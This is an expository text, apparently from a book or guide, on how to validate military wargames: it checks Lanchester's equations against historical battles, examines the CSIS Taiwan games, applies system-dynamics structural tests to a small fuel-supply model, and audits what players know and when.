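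Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, describes how Engel calculated each side's loss rate. Engel divided the total Japanese losses by the sum of the daily American strengths, which gave 0.0106, or one Japanese soldier lost per day for every 94 Americans ashore. He used this rate to reconstruct the Japanese strength day by day. A similar division gave an American loss rate of 0.0544, or one American put out of action by each Japanese soldier about every 18 days. The defenders were about five times as effective per head as the attackers, which is plausible for troops in caves and concrete. Engel plotted the American strength implied by these rates against the actual strength and judged by eye that they agreed.

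Stymfal measured the agreement with R², which equals 1 when a model reproduces the data exactly and 0 when it does no better than the data's average. Engel's version scored 0.9937. Samz (1972), in *Some Comments on Engel's "A Verification of Lanchester's Law"*, found that corrected data also fitted closely.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because Stymfal's best linear law still scored 0.90. A logarithmic law, in which a side's losses depend on its own numbers, not the enemy's, scored 0.94. He also tried equations in between these laws, and a wide range of them scored above 0.99.

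One reason is that troop strength is a running total, which hides daily errors. If an army of 60,000 lost 1,000 soldiers one day and none the next, and a model predicted losses of 500 every day, the model's figure for troop strength would never be wrong by more than 500. Its R² would be close to 1 although it explained none of the daily variation. Stymfal calculated the American loss rate separately for each day and found that it varied widely and drifted downwards, whereas Lanchester's equations assume a constant rate.

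Another weakness is that the Japanese figures between the first and last days come from the equations being tested, so nobody can compute the daily loss ratio that would distinguish the two laws. Iwo Jima was also an unusually simple battle, in which the defenders received no reinforcements and mostly stayed in their positions. Engel wrote that such analyses become more valuable when people repeat them often enough to draw general conclusions.

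### The Ardennes and Kursk

Later analysts could repeat the test on better data because historians had compiled daily figures for both sides in the Ardennes and at Kursk, the 1943 tank battle. The square law fitted these data poorly. Bracken found that the linear law best fitted ten days of the Ardennes campaign. In *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, Fricker (1998) used data from the whole campaign, added the air sorties and found that neither law fitted.

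Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester equations to the battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, explain why earlier studies of the Ardennes had disagreed. Many versions of the equations fit these battles about equally well, so small differences in method decide which one fits best. None of the basic laws fits particularly well. Pincombe and colleagues report that, for simple counts of soldiers, these fits had an R² below 0.1 for the Ardennes and around 0.1 for Kursk.

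In *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations*, Lucas and Dinges (2004) got a better fit to the Battle of Kursk by counting only the troops who fought on each day.

| Law | R² for American strength, Iwo Jima | R² for losses, Kursk |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.994 | 0.289 |
| Linear | 0.903 | 0.622 |
| Logarithmic | 0.941 | 0.535 |

The two columns measure different things, and losses are much harder to fit than a running total. Even so, the law that ranked first for Iwo Jima ranked last for Kursk. Lucas and Dinges then split Kursk into four phases, such as the German attack on prepared defences and the German withdrawal, and the scores for all three laws rose to about 0.8. But a model that used only the average losses in each phase also scored 0.8, so troop numbers added almost no information once the analysts knew what kind of fighting was going on.

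Pincombe and colleagues found that when the Soviets at Kursk had more troops relative to the Germans, they also lost more relative to the Germans. The square law predicts the opposite. One suggested explanation is that commanders send more troops where they expect heavier losses, but Pincombe and colleagues doubt it. They also found that for most of the battle, the weight of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired each day was unrelated to how many German soldiers were present. Lanchester's equations treat every soldier as a shooter, which was evidently wrong at Kursk.

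Fain chose 60 short engagements from the Italian campaign of 1943–44 because smaller battles might suit the equations better. The square law predicts that the larger force will have a better casualty ratio, while the linear law predicts that its size will make no difference. The larger force tended to do slightly worse, as an earlier study of battles between 1618 and 1905 had also found, but the relationship accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation. Having more troops was not a good predictor of victory either, and Fain concluded that tactics matter a good deal.

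A reviewer who finds Lanchester's equations in a game should therefore not accept "Iwo Jima confirmed them" as validation. An easy check is to run the game with each law in turn. If the sponsor's decision is the same each time, the choice of law does not matter for this use. If the decision changes, as it did against the 1,600 Red soldiers, the sponsor does not yet have the evidence to decide.

### How little one winner proves

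Sometimes a reviewer can compare a model with history only on who won. Suppose one model gave the side that really won a 70 per cent chance of winning, and another gave it 50 per cent. The result favours the first model by 0.7 ÷ 0.5, or only 1.4 to 1. A reviewer who had thought the two models equally likely to be right should now give the first about a 58 per cent chance of being right.

Adding more battles distinguishes the two models only slowly. If the first model is right to give its favourite a 70 per cent chance in every battle, the favourite will still lose about three in ten, and each loss counts against the model. Ten battles with seven wins for the favourite would support it over the rival by (0.7⁷ × 0.3³) ÷ 0.5¹⁰, or about 2.3 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 36 battles, and few wars include that many battles similar enough to pool. The reviewer learns more from each battle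 by testing numerical predictions, because a model that predicts losses between 350 and 450 can be wrong in far more ways than one that only names a likely winner.

### Professional games in hindsight

Armed forces seldom publish their games, but *Professional Wargaming* (Curry, 2020) compares several declassified sets of American, British and Canadian rules from the Cold War. Although all three countries were preparing for much the same war, the rules disagreed about what should have been simple physical facts.

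| Situation | Lowest figure | Highest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a Soviet T-62 tank hits and destroys a stationary British Chieftain at 750 metres | 6% | 96% |
| Chance that an American TOW missile hits and destroys a stationary T-62 at 750 metres | 26% | 83% |
| Reduction in a tank's risk when a slope hides most of it | 10% | 42% |

Differences in the rules' turn lengths do not explain the gap in the first row, because the 96 per cent is for a single shot and the 6 per cent is for a turn of 30 seconds. Curry did not compare the figures with real combat, so he cannot say which rule was closest, only that most must have been badly wrong.

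He does point to one likely source of error. A historical study by Rowlands concluded that soldiers shoot about ten times worse in realistic exercises than on a firing range, and about ten times worse again in live operations. A designer who took rifle hit rates from the range could therefore overstate them a hundredfold.

Curry also found an omission that may have mattered more than any hit rate. In 1980 a Soviet tank division on the offensive needed 1,073 tons of supplies a day and had 1,500 vehicles to carry them, but before 1973 it had only 250. He concludes that until the mid-1970s a Soviet attack on western Europe would have run out of supplies in three days if NATO had fought. None of the professional games he could examine represented the shortage, and even careful play can't reveal it in a game that leaves out trucks. He noticed it while playing a hobby game that counted them. The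 three-day figure is his own estimate for a war that never took place. Other designers may have spotted the problem, since most of the larger games are still secret or lost.

Hindsight can also mislead, since a game about the future can look wrong only because the war it describes has not started yet. Curry criticises a 2003 board game about Ukraine for assuming that Russia would send perhaps 150,000 troops and that NATO would immediately match them, when the fighting that began in 2014 was much smaller. That comparison was fair when he made it. In 2022, however, Russia invaded with a force on that scale, although NATO did not send an army to meet it.

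#### The US Naval War College between the wars

Curry compared the US Naval War College's 1936 rules and scenarios with the war that followed. The designers expected a decisive gun battle between battleships, fought mostly by day under centralised command, with aircraft in a minor role. In the Pacific war, air power dominated, most gunnery actions took place at night, and commanders had to act independently. The games also left out convoys. Even so, the college's interwar games are the usual example of games that predicted the future correctly, and Admiral Nimitz claimed in a 1950 speech there that only the kamikazes had come as a surprise.

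The designers could not have known about Japan's Long Lance torpedo, which could travel 20,000 metres, about as far as a cruiser's guns could fire. Until 1943 the US Navy did not realise the torpedo's range, and it blamed submarines for the hits on its cruisers. Curry rightly calls this a failure of intelligence and not of game design, but it was still a surprise, so Nimitz's claim that "absolutely nothing" was a surprise cannot be literally true.

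The historians Curry cites take a middle view. Lillard found that the scenarios often differed from the later war, but Friedman thinks the games probably made a vital difference to innovation in tactics and strategy. Caffrey considers them flawed but very useful. Curry warns against judging the games by their rules alone, because a rule writer has to provide for battles that nobody expects to fight.

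Rubel adds that the games repeatedly and correctly indicated that a fleet sailing to relieve the Philippines would need bases in the Mariana, Caroline and Marshall islands on the way. Even so, advocates of sailing there directly from Hawaii prevailed in the navy until the mid-1930s. The games were therefore poor at predicting events but good for finding problems in a plan.

A British naval team had a better way of keeping its games accurate during the Battle of the Atlantic. From 1942 to 1945 it re-enacted recent U-boat attacks on convoys, using the escorts' reports to work out where the submarines must have been. The team used the games to devise new tactics, taught them to escort commanders, and then assessed on the game floor how the tactics had worked at sea. Each new attack gave the team a case it had not used to build the game. Designers who model a war that has not happened don't get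 new cases like these.

### Dice and repeated runs

Rubel describes a teaching game at the Naval War College in which a small Red force did heavy damage to a larger Blue fleet. Red could score a hit only by rolling a 1 or 2 on a ten-sided die, and it did so five times in a row. A frustrated Blue player complained that this was "a dice game, not a capabilities game". The chance that five given rolls all come up 1 or 2 is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000.

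Rubel suspects that the many small factors behind a die roll would combine this way even less often in a real battle. He may be right, but the figure of 3 in 10,000 makes the event look rarer than it was, because nobody had picked out those five rolls in advance and players will remember a lucky streak wherever it falls. In a game with 100 such rolls, the chance of at least one run of five is about 1 in 41, so a centre that runs many games should expect to see one eventually.

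Most wargames take place only once, so a sponsor may be looking at the one-in-41 result without knowing it. Some designers avoid the problem with a fixed table, in which the same ratio of forces always gives the same result. That makes the effect of the players' decisions clearer, but it hides how much a plan depends on luck. Designers can instead keep the dice and, after the game, have a computer replay the decisive engagement a thousand times with the same forces and orders. If Red won the engagement in the game but wins only a handful of the replays, the analysts know that the result was a fluke. They still can't recover the rest of the game, because every later decision followed from that result.

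Repeating a whole game costs more and proves less than sponsors tend to assume. Suppose Blue's defence holds in all of 24 independent runs. If its true chance of failure is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)²⁴, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 12 per cent. The sponsor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the defence fails in fewer than about one game in eight. Lowering that bound to 1 per cent would take 299 runs without a failure, which is easy with a computer simulation but not feasible with human players. Even 299 runs measure only how often the defence fails in the game. If the combat table sets Blue's hit rate at twice its real value, every run contains that error.

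### Twenty-four invasions of Taiwan

The best-known recent game with repeated runs comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) reports 24 runs of the game, which simulates a Chinese amphibious invasion of Taiwan. In most scenarios, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of service members.

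Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis* explains that the team ran its base case in three of the 24 games and used different assumptions in the other 21. The base case used the values that the designers thought most likely. It assumed, for example, that Chinese amphibious troops would be as competent as American ones were in 1944 and 1945. Cancian and colleagues group the other games into pessimistic and optimistic scenarios, a scenario in which Taiwan stands alone, and one they call Ragnarok.

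The 12 per cent bound therefore does not apply here, because it requires 24 independent runs of the same scenario. Even if the defence had held in all three runs, the same calculation would allow a failure rate of up to 63 per cent.

Changing the assumptions was still a good use of the runs, because nobody knows how competent the Chinese landing force would be or whether Japan would let American aircraft fight from its bases. Repeating the base case 24 times would have measured precisely how much chance affects the result, but only under one set of assumptions. Varying them lets the designers look for the ones that change the result. If the defence holds even when several assumptions favour China, a sponsor who is unsure about those assumptions can worry about them less. If the defence fails as soon as one assumption changes, that assumption is the one to investigate next.

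The sponsor should not read "most scenarios" as a probability, because the designers chose the scenarios rather than drawing them at random from the wars that might happen. If the team had replaced ten optimistic or middling runs with ten more in which Taiwan stands alone, the share of successful defences might have changed a great deal, even though the real balance of forces would have been the same. To turn the results into odds, an analyst would have to estimate how likely each scenario is, and the game supplies no evidence for that.

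The runs also share one set of rules. This removed the variation that would have come from umpires' personal judgement, but any error in the rules would affect the whole series. Another team's game is a partial check on such errors, and Cancian and colleagues devote a section of their report to why their results differ from those of classified Pentagon games. *Lights Out?* describes how CSIS later used the same approach to study a blockade of Taiwan, with 26 games over a wide variety of scenarios. The success rates of the two series should not be combined, because an invasion and a blockade are different problems.

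### Counting results across unrelated games

Some organisations have nevertheless tried to combine results from games that had even less in common. Rubel describes a large military organisation that wanted more value from the games the American services were already paying for, so it built a system that combined their findings and gave more weight to those that appeared more often.

Rubel thinks the idea had some merit but that the organisation carried it out badly. The system mostly recorded the opinions of senior experts who had attended the games, rather than what happened in play. Organisers also tended to invite the same experts to game after game. If an admiral who distrusts small ships said so at ten games, the system would record one man's view as ten findings.

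Counting events instead of comments would not solve the problem. Rubel imagines two games in which several littoral combat ships (small warships for coastal waters) are sunk. The first game is about the ship, and its umpires assess the ship's defences closely. The second is about command and control, and its umpires sink ships to give the staffs losses to report. An analyst who adds the losses together will conclude that the ship is vulnerable, although only the first game examined this closely. Players also leave valuable ships exposed more readily in games than they would in a war, and umpires rarely note when this has happened, so analysts cannot subtract those losses later.

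Rubel would still compare games, as long as nobody draws conclusions from how often something happened. One game might reveal a flaw in how ground troops request air support, and another might reveal a shortage of the preferred bombs. A planner can check each finding outside the game that produced it, and the two together give a fuller picture of what is wrong with air support than either does alone.

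## Checking that events unfold for the right reasons

A game can reach the right result by accident. Suppose an army has the record of an exercise in which a brigade started with 600 tons of fuel, received an average of 100 tons a day, burned 150 and ran out at the end of the twelfth day. A designer models the brigade's supply but mistakenly has the trucks deliver only 50 tons a day and the vehicles burn only 100. The stock still falls by 50 tons a day, so the modeled brigade also runs out at the end of day 12, and the model passes a test that compares only outcomes.

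The army then uses the model to estimate how long the brigade could hold out if Red cut the road. The two errors cancelled only while the trucks were running. With no deliveries, the model's fuel lasts 600 ÷ 100 = 6 days, but the real brigade's would last 600 ÷ 150 = 4. If a relief column needs five days to arrive, planners who trust the model will approve a plan that leaves the brigade without fuel for the last day.

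This model fails the standard that Barlas (1994) sets in *Model Validation in System Dynamics*, which is "right behavior for the right reasons". System dynamics models how stocks, such as fuel or troops, rise and fall as flows fill and drain them. In this field, a critic can refute a model by showing that one of its equations conflicts with a known causal relationship, even if the output matches the historical record. Barlas would therefore test a model's structure before its accuracy. A quick comparison with history can come before both tests, but a match deserves little credit until the structure has passed.

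### Testing a small supply model

Jay Forrester and Peter Senge published the standard list of such tests in 1980. It has 17 tests, which *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling* describes as falling into three broad categories, including tests of structure and tests of behaviour. Barlas put many of them into a sequence. It begins by comparing each equation and number with what people know about the real system, and here that is enough to expose both mistakes. The truck's manual gives a load of 5 tons, not 2.5, and fuel receipts show that each vehicle burns 0.75 tons a day, not 0.5. The corrected model is:

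- Deliveries = 80 trucks × 5 tons per trip × 0.25 trips per day = 100 tons per day
- Use = 200 vehicles × 0.75 tons per vehicle per day = 150 tons per day
- Tomorrow's stock = today's stock + one day's deliveries − one day's use

The next test is whether the units of measurement are consistent. Trucks multiplied by tons per trip and trips per day give tons per day, so the model passes. If the designer had forgotten the trips and multiplied by a "road factor" of 0.25 to get the right number, the answer would be in tons, not tons per day. Barlas does not let a model pass by using a scaling number with no real-world meaning. One reason is that if the depot moved closer and the trucks made a trip every two days, nobody would know that the road factor had to change.

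The extreme-condition test sets a value to its limit. With no trucks, the fuel stock falls to zero after four days and to −150 tons after five, but the vehicles keep driving, so the model fails the test. The ordinary run did not reveal this fault because it ended on the day the fuel ran out. Barlas points out that people can predict a real system's behaviour more easily in extreme conditions than in normal ones. A quartermaster may not know how much fuel will be left on day 8, but knows that a tank with no fuel stops. The designer should add a rule that vehicles cannot burn more fuel than the brigade has, then repeat the test.

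The boundary test asks whether the model includes everything that matters for its purpose. The trucks also burn perhaps 3 tons of fuel a day between them, but including this shortens the twelve days by less than one. The distance to the depot matters more. Suppose the brigade starts 200 kilometres from the depot and advances 20 kilometres a day, so that each trip takes longer than the last. Deliveries fall from 100 tons on the first day to about 59 on the eighth, and the brigade runs out of fuel on the ninth. The model's boundary is therefore adequate for a stationary brigade but not for one that advances. In *Alternative Tests for the Selection of Model Variables*, Mass and Senge recommend choosing variables this way, by their effect on the whole model's behaviour, and argue that statistical tests on a single equation are less suited to the job.

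To test sensitivity, the reviewer changes one number at a time. Starting with ten per cent more fuel makes the supply last 13.2 days instead of 12. Ten per cent more use per vehicle cuts it to 600 ÷ 65, or about 9.2 days, because the result depends on a small difference between two large flows. The army should therefore measure fuel use more carefully than the opening stock. Barlas also requires the reviewer to ask whether the real system would be equally sensitive. It might not be, since a real commander who saw fuel falling fast would probably cancel some patrols. If the brigade has standing orders to ration fuel, the model should include them.

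The reviewer waits until then to compare the model's behaviour over time with the record. Barlas looks for matching patterns, such as trends, periods and the size of swings, rather than agreement at every point. In the exercise, all 80 trucks travelled in one convoy, which brought 400 tons on the mornings of days 1, 5 and 9.

| Stock at end of day (tons) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
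| Exercise | 850 | 400 | 650 | 200 | 450 | 0 |
| Model | 550 | 400 | 350 | 200 | 150 | 0 |

The real and modeled fuel stocks match exactly every fourth day, but the real stock rises and falls in a four-day cycle while the model's falls in a straight line. The difference would not matter to an army that only wanted to know its total fuel use, but it matters a great deal if Red might raid the road. If a raid destroys the fuel arriving on day 5, the model's brigade loses 100 tons and lasts until the end of day 10, whereas the real brigade would lose 400 tons and stop on day 7. To fix this, the designer only has to change the timing of the deliveries.

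Someone other than the designer should run these tests, or at least watch them, because a designer who believes that trucks arrive every day is unlikely to check for the convoy. Balderstone, of Victoria University of Wellington, notes that Forrester and Senge wanted validation to include people who had not helped to build the model.

### Asking experts to tell the records apart

Another test, associated with a 1980 paper by Lee Schruben, uses experts who know the real system well but may be unable to put their knowledge into equations. The reviewer puts real and simulated records into the same format, mixes them and asks an expert which are which. A quartermaster shown the fuel logs above would quickly notice that fuel arrives every day in some of them. The expert's reasons are often more useful than the number of correct answers, because the designer can use them to find what to repair.

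Suppose the expert judges 20 records, and a coin toss has decided whether each one is real or simulated. A guesser would get 15 or more right about 2 per cent of the time, and 14 or more about 6 per cent of the time. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, the expert therefore needs at least 15 correct answers to show an ability to do better than guessing.

An expert who scores 14 may still be able to tell the records apart, so the score does not show that the simulation is realistic. An expert who can identify 70 per cent of such records will score below 15 in about 58 per cent of tests, and is about five times as likely as someone guessing to score exactly 14. Barlas notes that, in general, a statistical test gives strong evidence when it rejects the claim of no difference and very weak evidence when it fails to, although in validation the modeller wants a failure to reject.

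A reviewer who wants evidence of similarity needs more records and a limit, set in advance, on how accurate the experts' answers can be. With 100 records, 59 correct answers are enough to beat guessing at the 5 per cent level, and an expert with 70 per cent accuracy would almost always reach that score. The right limit depends on the purpose. Barlas similarly objects to the customary 5 per cent level because people set it without regard to what the model is for.

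Low scores also need careful interpretation. Webster and Amos (2019), who used this kind of test on simulated crowds, asked separately whether observers can distinguish real crowds from simulated ones and whether they can identify which are real. An expert who labels all 20 records wrongly has still separated the two groups perfectly. That is strong evidence that the records differ, and also that the expert has a mistaken idea of what real ones look like. Experts can also share a designer's mistakes. If both wrongly assume that hit rates in battle match those on the firing range, that shared error will make the simulated battles look right to the expert.

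### Tracing a result backwards

Many wargames have few equations to test, because people make the decisions and umpires decide much of what follows. Rubel suggests treating the record of such a game as artificial military history and studying it the way Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*, studied real campaigns. In Clausewitz's critical analysis, the critic establishes the facts, traces effects back to their causes, and then evaluates the means the commander used.

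In a game, events result from the players' decisions and the umpires' rulings, and the designers' assumptions influence both. If a Blue brigade surrenders on day 8, for example, a reviewer could trace the result as follows.

| Step | What the record shows | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The brigade surrendered on day 8 | Whether the fuel log supports it |
| Ruling | Red's drones destroyed the day 5 convoy | Whether the umpire used the right table |
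| Decision | Blue sent all its trucks together, without an escort | Whether Blue had a better option and knew about it |
| Assumption | Red's drones can reach the road | Whether their real range is long enough |

For each link in the chain of events, the reviewer asks whether the surrender would still have happened if that link had been different. If the real drones can't reach the road, the surrender could not have happened this way, however sensible the rulings and decisions were. If they can, the reviewer moves to Clausewitz's third step and asks whether Blue should have sent four smaller convoys. Reviewers can trace events this way only if the umpires and players write down their reasons during play, since people who know how a game ended will find it hard to remember what they expected.

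Clausewitz accepted that analysis of a real war cannot identify every cause, and that the critic must at some point take the outcome as evidence of causes nobody can see. Rubel does not allow this for games. An unexplained defeat in a real war may reflect something about war that the critic has missed, but in a game it may be due only to a die roll. If analysts trace the result back to a lucky roll, the sponsor has learned nothing about the enemy from that roll.

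### Finding game artefacts

A backward trace is also the main way to find game artefacts. A second umpire can catch the simplest kind, such as a ruling from the wrong weapons table, by rechecking the rulings on decisive engagements, preferably before players base further decisions on them.

A missing higher command is harder to notice because there is no wrong entry to find. For each important decision, the reviewer has to ask who would have had to approve it in reality and how long that would have taken. Games often lack this layer. *Wargaming Strategic Linkage*, a study by the American research organisation CNA, reported that the Naval War College had no consensus and no established method for linking the strategic, operational and tactical levels in one game. According to Rubel, a practical reason for leaving out free play at the top is that political leaders who can refuse to fight tend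 to disrupt the battle the other players came for.

The end of play can also produce an artefact. Players know there is no "tomorrow" to provide for after the last move, as Rubel puts it, so they have no reason to save anything. If Blue fires about 40 missiles on each of the first five days and 200 on the sixth and last, the reviewer should suspect that Blue was firing missiles a real commander would have kept. Designers can reduce the problem by not announcing when play will stop, or by asking Blue to plan day 7 with whatever is left.

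Umpires sometimes defend an artefact by saying that something similar could happen in a real war. Rubel rejects this defence even for a faulty display that shows a unit in the wrong place, unless the designers deliberately built such failures into the game. The defence would excuse almost any error, and it gives no reason to think the failure would happen at that moment or have that effect.

### Global 2000

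The Naval War College's Global 2000 shows how much a missing higher command can matter. The game ran from 14 to 25 August 2000 with about 600 invited players and guests. Watman, then chairman of the college's War Gaming Department, describes it in *Global 2000* (2001). Its subject was network-centric operations, in which computer links give every part of a force the same information so the whole force can act faster.

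The scenario was set in 2010. Red was preparing a surprise attack on Brown, an ally of Blue, under cover of an annual exercise. Blue had a grid of networked sensors, which found Red's forces while they were massing and indicated that some would soon disperse. Blue's national command decided that it had "unambiguous warning" and approved large-scale strikes before Red attacked. Red still managed to occupy part of Brown and hit Blue's ships and aircraft, but it never recovered from the strikes. The controllers stopped play when Blue was about to retake the last of the territory.

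According to Rubel, the college's official report of December 2000 gave "glowing endorsements of networked speed of command". Rubel had watched the game and disagreed. A small cell of experts inside the control group had played Blue's national command, and under pressure from the game's directors they made quick, streamlined and aggressive decisions. These decisions let the commanders below them strike first and win a smashing victory. He suspects that the experts were also bolder, as players usually are, because no real lives were at risk. Rubel concluded that the national command was too unrealistic for the game to support the report's verdict on speed.

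A reviewer who traces the victory back finds that it depended on how quickly Blue's staff planned a strike and how quickly the national command approved it. The network might have shortened the planning, but the approval time depended on the cell. Suppose Red's forces will disperse in 24 hours, and the staff need 12 hours to plan a strike without the network and 4 with it.

| Time to approve the strike | Total without network | Total with network | Does the network decide the result? |
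|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 14 hours | 6 hours | No, Blue is in time either way |
| 16 hours | 28 hours | 20 hours | Yes |
| 48 hours | 60 hours | 52 hours | No, Blue is late either way |

With these invented figures, the network changes the outcome only if approval takes between 12 and 20 hours. A very fast cell could therefore have made the network look decisive when an ordinary staff would also have struck in time. To separate the two causes, the college would have needed to play the scenario with and without the network, using the same realistic approval delay, but it could hold a game this elaborate only once a year.

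Watman does not dispute that the politics were unrealistic. The designers deliberately left out nearly all political constraints, as a "laboratory condition", to see what network-centric operations would look like at full speed. He also warns against drawing broad conclusions about a concept from one set of players in one scenario. But he thinks the pressure to strike early was probably real rather than an artefact of the game. Information about massed troops loses its value once they disperse, so a commander who has it will want to use it quickly. He reports that even in this permissive game, the commanders pressed for faster action than the political leadership wanted.

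Both men can be right because they are defending different claims. Removing political limits is a reasonable way to find out what commanders would do with better information, and Watman's argument about the incentive to strike doesn't depend on who won. But if the sponsor claims that speed of command wins wars, leaving out those limits is a defect, because a real government might not have let commanders act that fast. As Rubel describes it, the report's endorsement depended on this stronger claim.

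Watman's account also gives reason to doubt that the network worked as intended. Within an hour, players were overloading it with large files. Anyone could edit and repost a message, so players lost track of which version of an order was authoritative, and commanders struggled to find the important items. Watman credits the sensor grid with much of the victory. That may be correct within the game, but the grid was a futuristic system whose accuracy was an assumption.

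### How much detail to include

Although Global 2000 suffered from an omission, many experienced designers advise putting less into a game. In *Optimizing Contextual Realism*, a presentation from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Booth (2023) argues that perfect realism is both impossible and undesirable, because it tires players and distracts from the central question. She tells designers to identify that question, list everything they might include, divide the list into essential items and "nice to haves", and delete the "nice to haves". They should repeat this until the game is simple enough, then try it out on players. She makes an exception for some training simulators, which need nearly complete fidelity.

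Surplus detail can hide the effect of a cause, and a sponsor can calculate how many more games are needed to detect it. Suppose a new radio shortens a battle by one day on average, and the length of battles varies by chance with a standard deviation of one day. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent level, analysts need about 16 games with the radio and 16 without it. If the designers add random weather and breakdowns that raise the standard deviation to three days, analysts need nine times as many games, about 144 of each, even though the added factors may be realistic. Designers who need these factors can sometimes avoid the extra games by using the same weather and breakdowns in both sets.

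Omissions can also make a game harder to play because, as Booth points out, players have to keep any departure from what they expect in mind while they decide. A more serious problem with her method, and with Rubel's rule on fidelity, is that designers have to know in advance what is essential. She suggests consulting theory, experts and conventional wisdom, but the same essential element can be missing from all of them, as seems to have happened with the Cold War games that left out Soviet supply trucks. Designers of a game about the speed of military command could easily have judged a slow national government nice to have but not essential.

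Bowden and Williams (2013), who work on the modernisation of the Australian Army, observe in *A Framework for Determining the Validation of Analytical Campaigns in Defence Experimentation* that the more realistic a problem is, the harder it is to measure the effect of any one variable. They therefore use several methods in turn, with different levels of detail. Analysts begin with something realistic, such as a wargame, to find out which factors seem to matter. They then remove the least important ones and study the rest in computer simulations and mathematical models, where causes are easier to isolate. Finally, they test the answers in a realistic setting, or at least show them to experts, to see whether they still hold.

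The army used this approach in 2003 to compare ten combinations of mortars and artillery. The results changed several projects in its procurement plan, although that doesn't show the study was right. The study's main weakness was again an omission, because it covered four fire missions but only one brigade plan in one set of terrain.

Moving between methods seems better than generally preferring either detail or simplicity, though it costs more than a single game. A sponsor who can afford only one game can still apply the boundary test on paper. For each factor the designers propose to leave out, someone estimates how far it could change the result and compares that with the error that would reverse the decision. The trucks' own fuel could be left out for most purposes, but the time a national command needs to approve a strike could not be if approval might take two days and the target will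 be gone in one.

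## Checking who knows what, and when

A wargame with accurate weapons, terrain and supply can still mislead if its players know too much. Suppose a Blue convoy is steaming at 10 knots when a patrol aircraft sights a Red squadron 180 nautical miles ahead, heading straight for the convoy at 20 knots. The aircraft's report would take six hours to reach a real convoy commander. The two forces close at 30 knots and meet after six hours, so the warning would arrive as Red opens fire.

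The game has two-hour turns and puts the sighting on the commander's map at once, so the commander learns of the squadron six hours, or three turns, too early. If the convoy immediately turns 90 degrees and Red keeps its course, the two forces never come within 80 miles of each other. Even if every hit rate in the game is correct, that doesn't fix the error, because no shots are fired. A navy that used this game to decide how many escorts its convoys need would probably buy too few.

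Reports can also be too reliable. A squadron at 20 knots can travel 120 miles in any direction in six hours, so a commander who receives a six-hour-old sighting has to consider a circle of about 45,000 square miles. If the designers delay the report by three turns but mark Red's current position, they have removed only part of the error, because the marker should show where Red was when it was sighted.

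### The information audit

A reviewer can find these errors with an information audit, which takes one player at a time and compares what they learn in the game with what their real counterpart would learn. Here is an audit for the convoy commander, with invented figures.

| Item | Real source | Who would receive it | Delay | Error rate | What the game supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red squadron's position | Patrol aircraft | Headquarters ashore, then the convoy commander | 6 hours | 1 report in 5 gives the wrong place or type of ship | True position, at once |
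| Damage to Red's ships | Escorts' lookouts | Convoy commander | 10 minutes | 1 claim in 2 is false | True damage, at the end of the turn |
| Escorts' fuel | Escorts' signals | Convoy commander | 1 day | Under 5 per cent | True figure, at once |
| Weather ahead | Forecasters ashore | All Blue ships | 12 hours | 1 forecast in 4 is wrong | Nothing |

The fuel figure is too accurate, but this hardly matters unless an escort is about to run out of fuel. The damage reports are too accurate and too slow, because a report that should take ten minutes may have to wait almost two hours for the turn to end. The commander gets no weather forecast, although a real commander would use one to choose a route. Booth's advice on realism includes giving players the information they need to act reasonably, so an audit should look for missing items as well as surplus ones.

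The reviewer can find out whether an error in the game matters by replaying the decisive engagement with the real delay and error rate. If the navy would buy the same number of escorts either way, the designers can leave the game as it is. The error rates are usually the hardest part of the table to fill in. Live exercises are a good source for them, because the organisers know where every ship was and can compare this with the lookouts' reports.

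### Separate rooms, hidden maps and umpires' reports

Designers have controlled what players know for two centuries. In early Kriegsspiel, the Prussian army's wargame, each team sat in its own room, as Schuurman describes. The umpire, usually a senior officer, told both teams what forces and mission they had, and the teams handed in written directions each turn. Separate rooms stop players from overhearing the enemy's plans, but they require more space and messengers and slow the game down.

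Players also need separate maps. *The Prussian* (2019), the website of a research group that stages Kriegsspiel with reconstructed pieces, explains that each team has its own map and tokens, writes orders to imaginary subordinates and receives written messages. The tokens on a team's map show only where the team believes the units are. Someone must also keep the umpire's map accurate, and a copying error can mislead a team. Board Game Matcher's *Rules for the Conduct of the War-Game*, a hobby site's summary of an 1862 rulebook, describes three sets of maps and a rule that players whose units are apart may not talk, even if they are on the same side. Their messages go by courier and arrive late.

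According to *What is Kriegsspiel?*, a guide for present-day players, the umpire includes in each report only what the player could observe, and reveals the true map at the end for a critique. Players don't need to know the rules, so they can't work out their chances from a combat table that no real commander has. But they also can't tell when the umpire has misapplied the table.

This method takes a lot of work. If an umpire needs three minutes to write a report, and eight players each need one every turn, the reports take 24 minutes a turn. If each turn covers two hours of a three-day operation, there are 36 turns, and the umpire would spend more than 14 hours writing. Several umpires could share the job, but they would have to agree on what had happened.

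Designers can save effort by separating only the players who would be far apart in reality. *Kriegsspiel at the German Command and Staff College* describes a game in which each team represented the staff of one division, shared a map and talked freely, as officers in one headquarters would. A computer can also send each player the right reports almost instantly, though a single programming fault may mislead everyone.

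### Designed uncertainty and display errors

Rubel accepts uncertainty that designers build into a game. If Blue's map shows only what its reconnaissance could see, Blue may wrongly assume that an empty stretch of sea is safe. A real commander could make the same mistake, and analysts can trace the resulting loss to Blue's decision not to search there. Rubel adds that the rules creating this uncertainty normally limit how wrong a player's information can be. For example, a rule might place a sighted ship up to 20 miles from its true position.

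Suppose a software fault places the Red squadron 200 miles from its true position, and the convoy sails into it. Rubel does not allow the umpires to excuse the result as the "fog of war", the traditional name for the confusion of battle, or to explain it afterwards as a Red computer attack or a sophisticated deception, though they may be tempted to.

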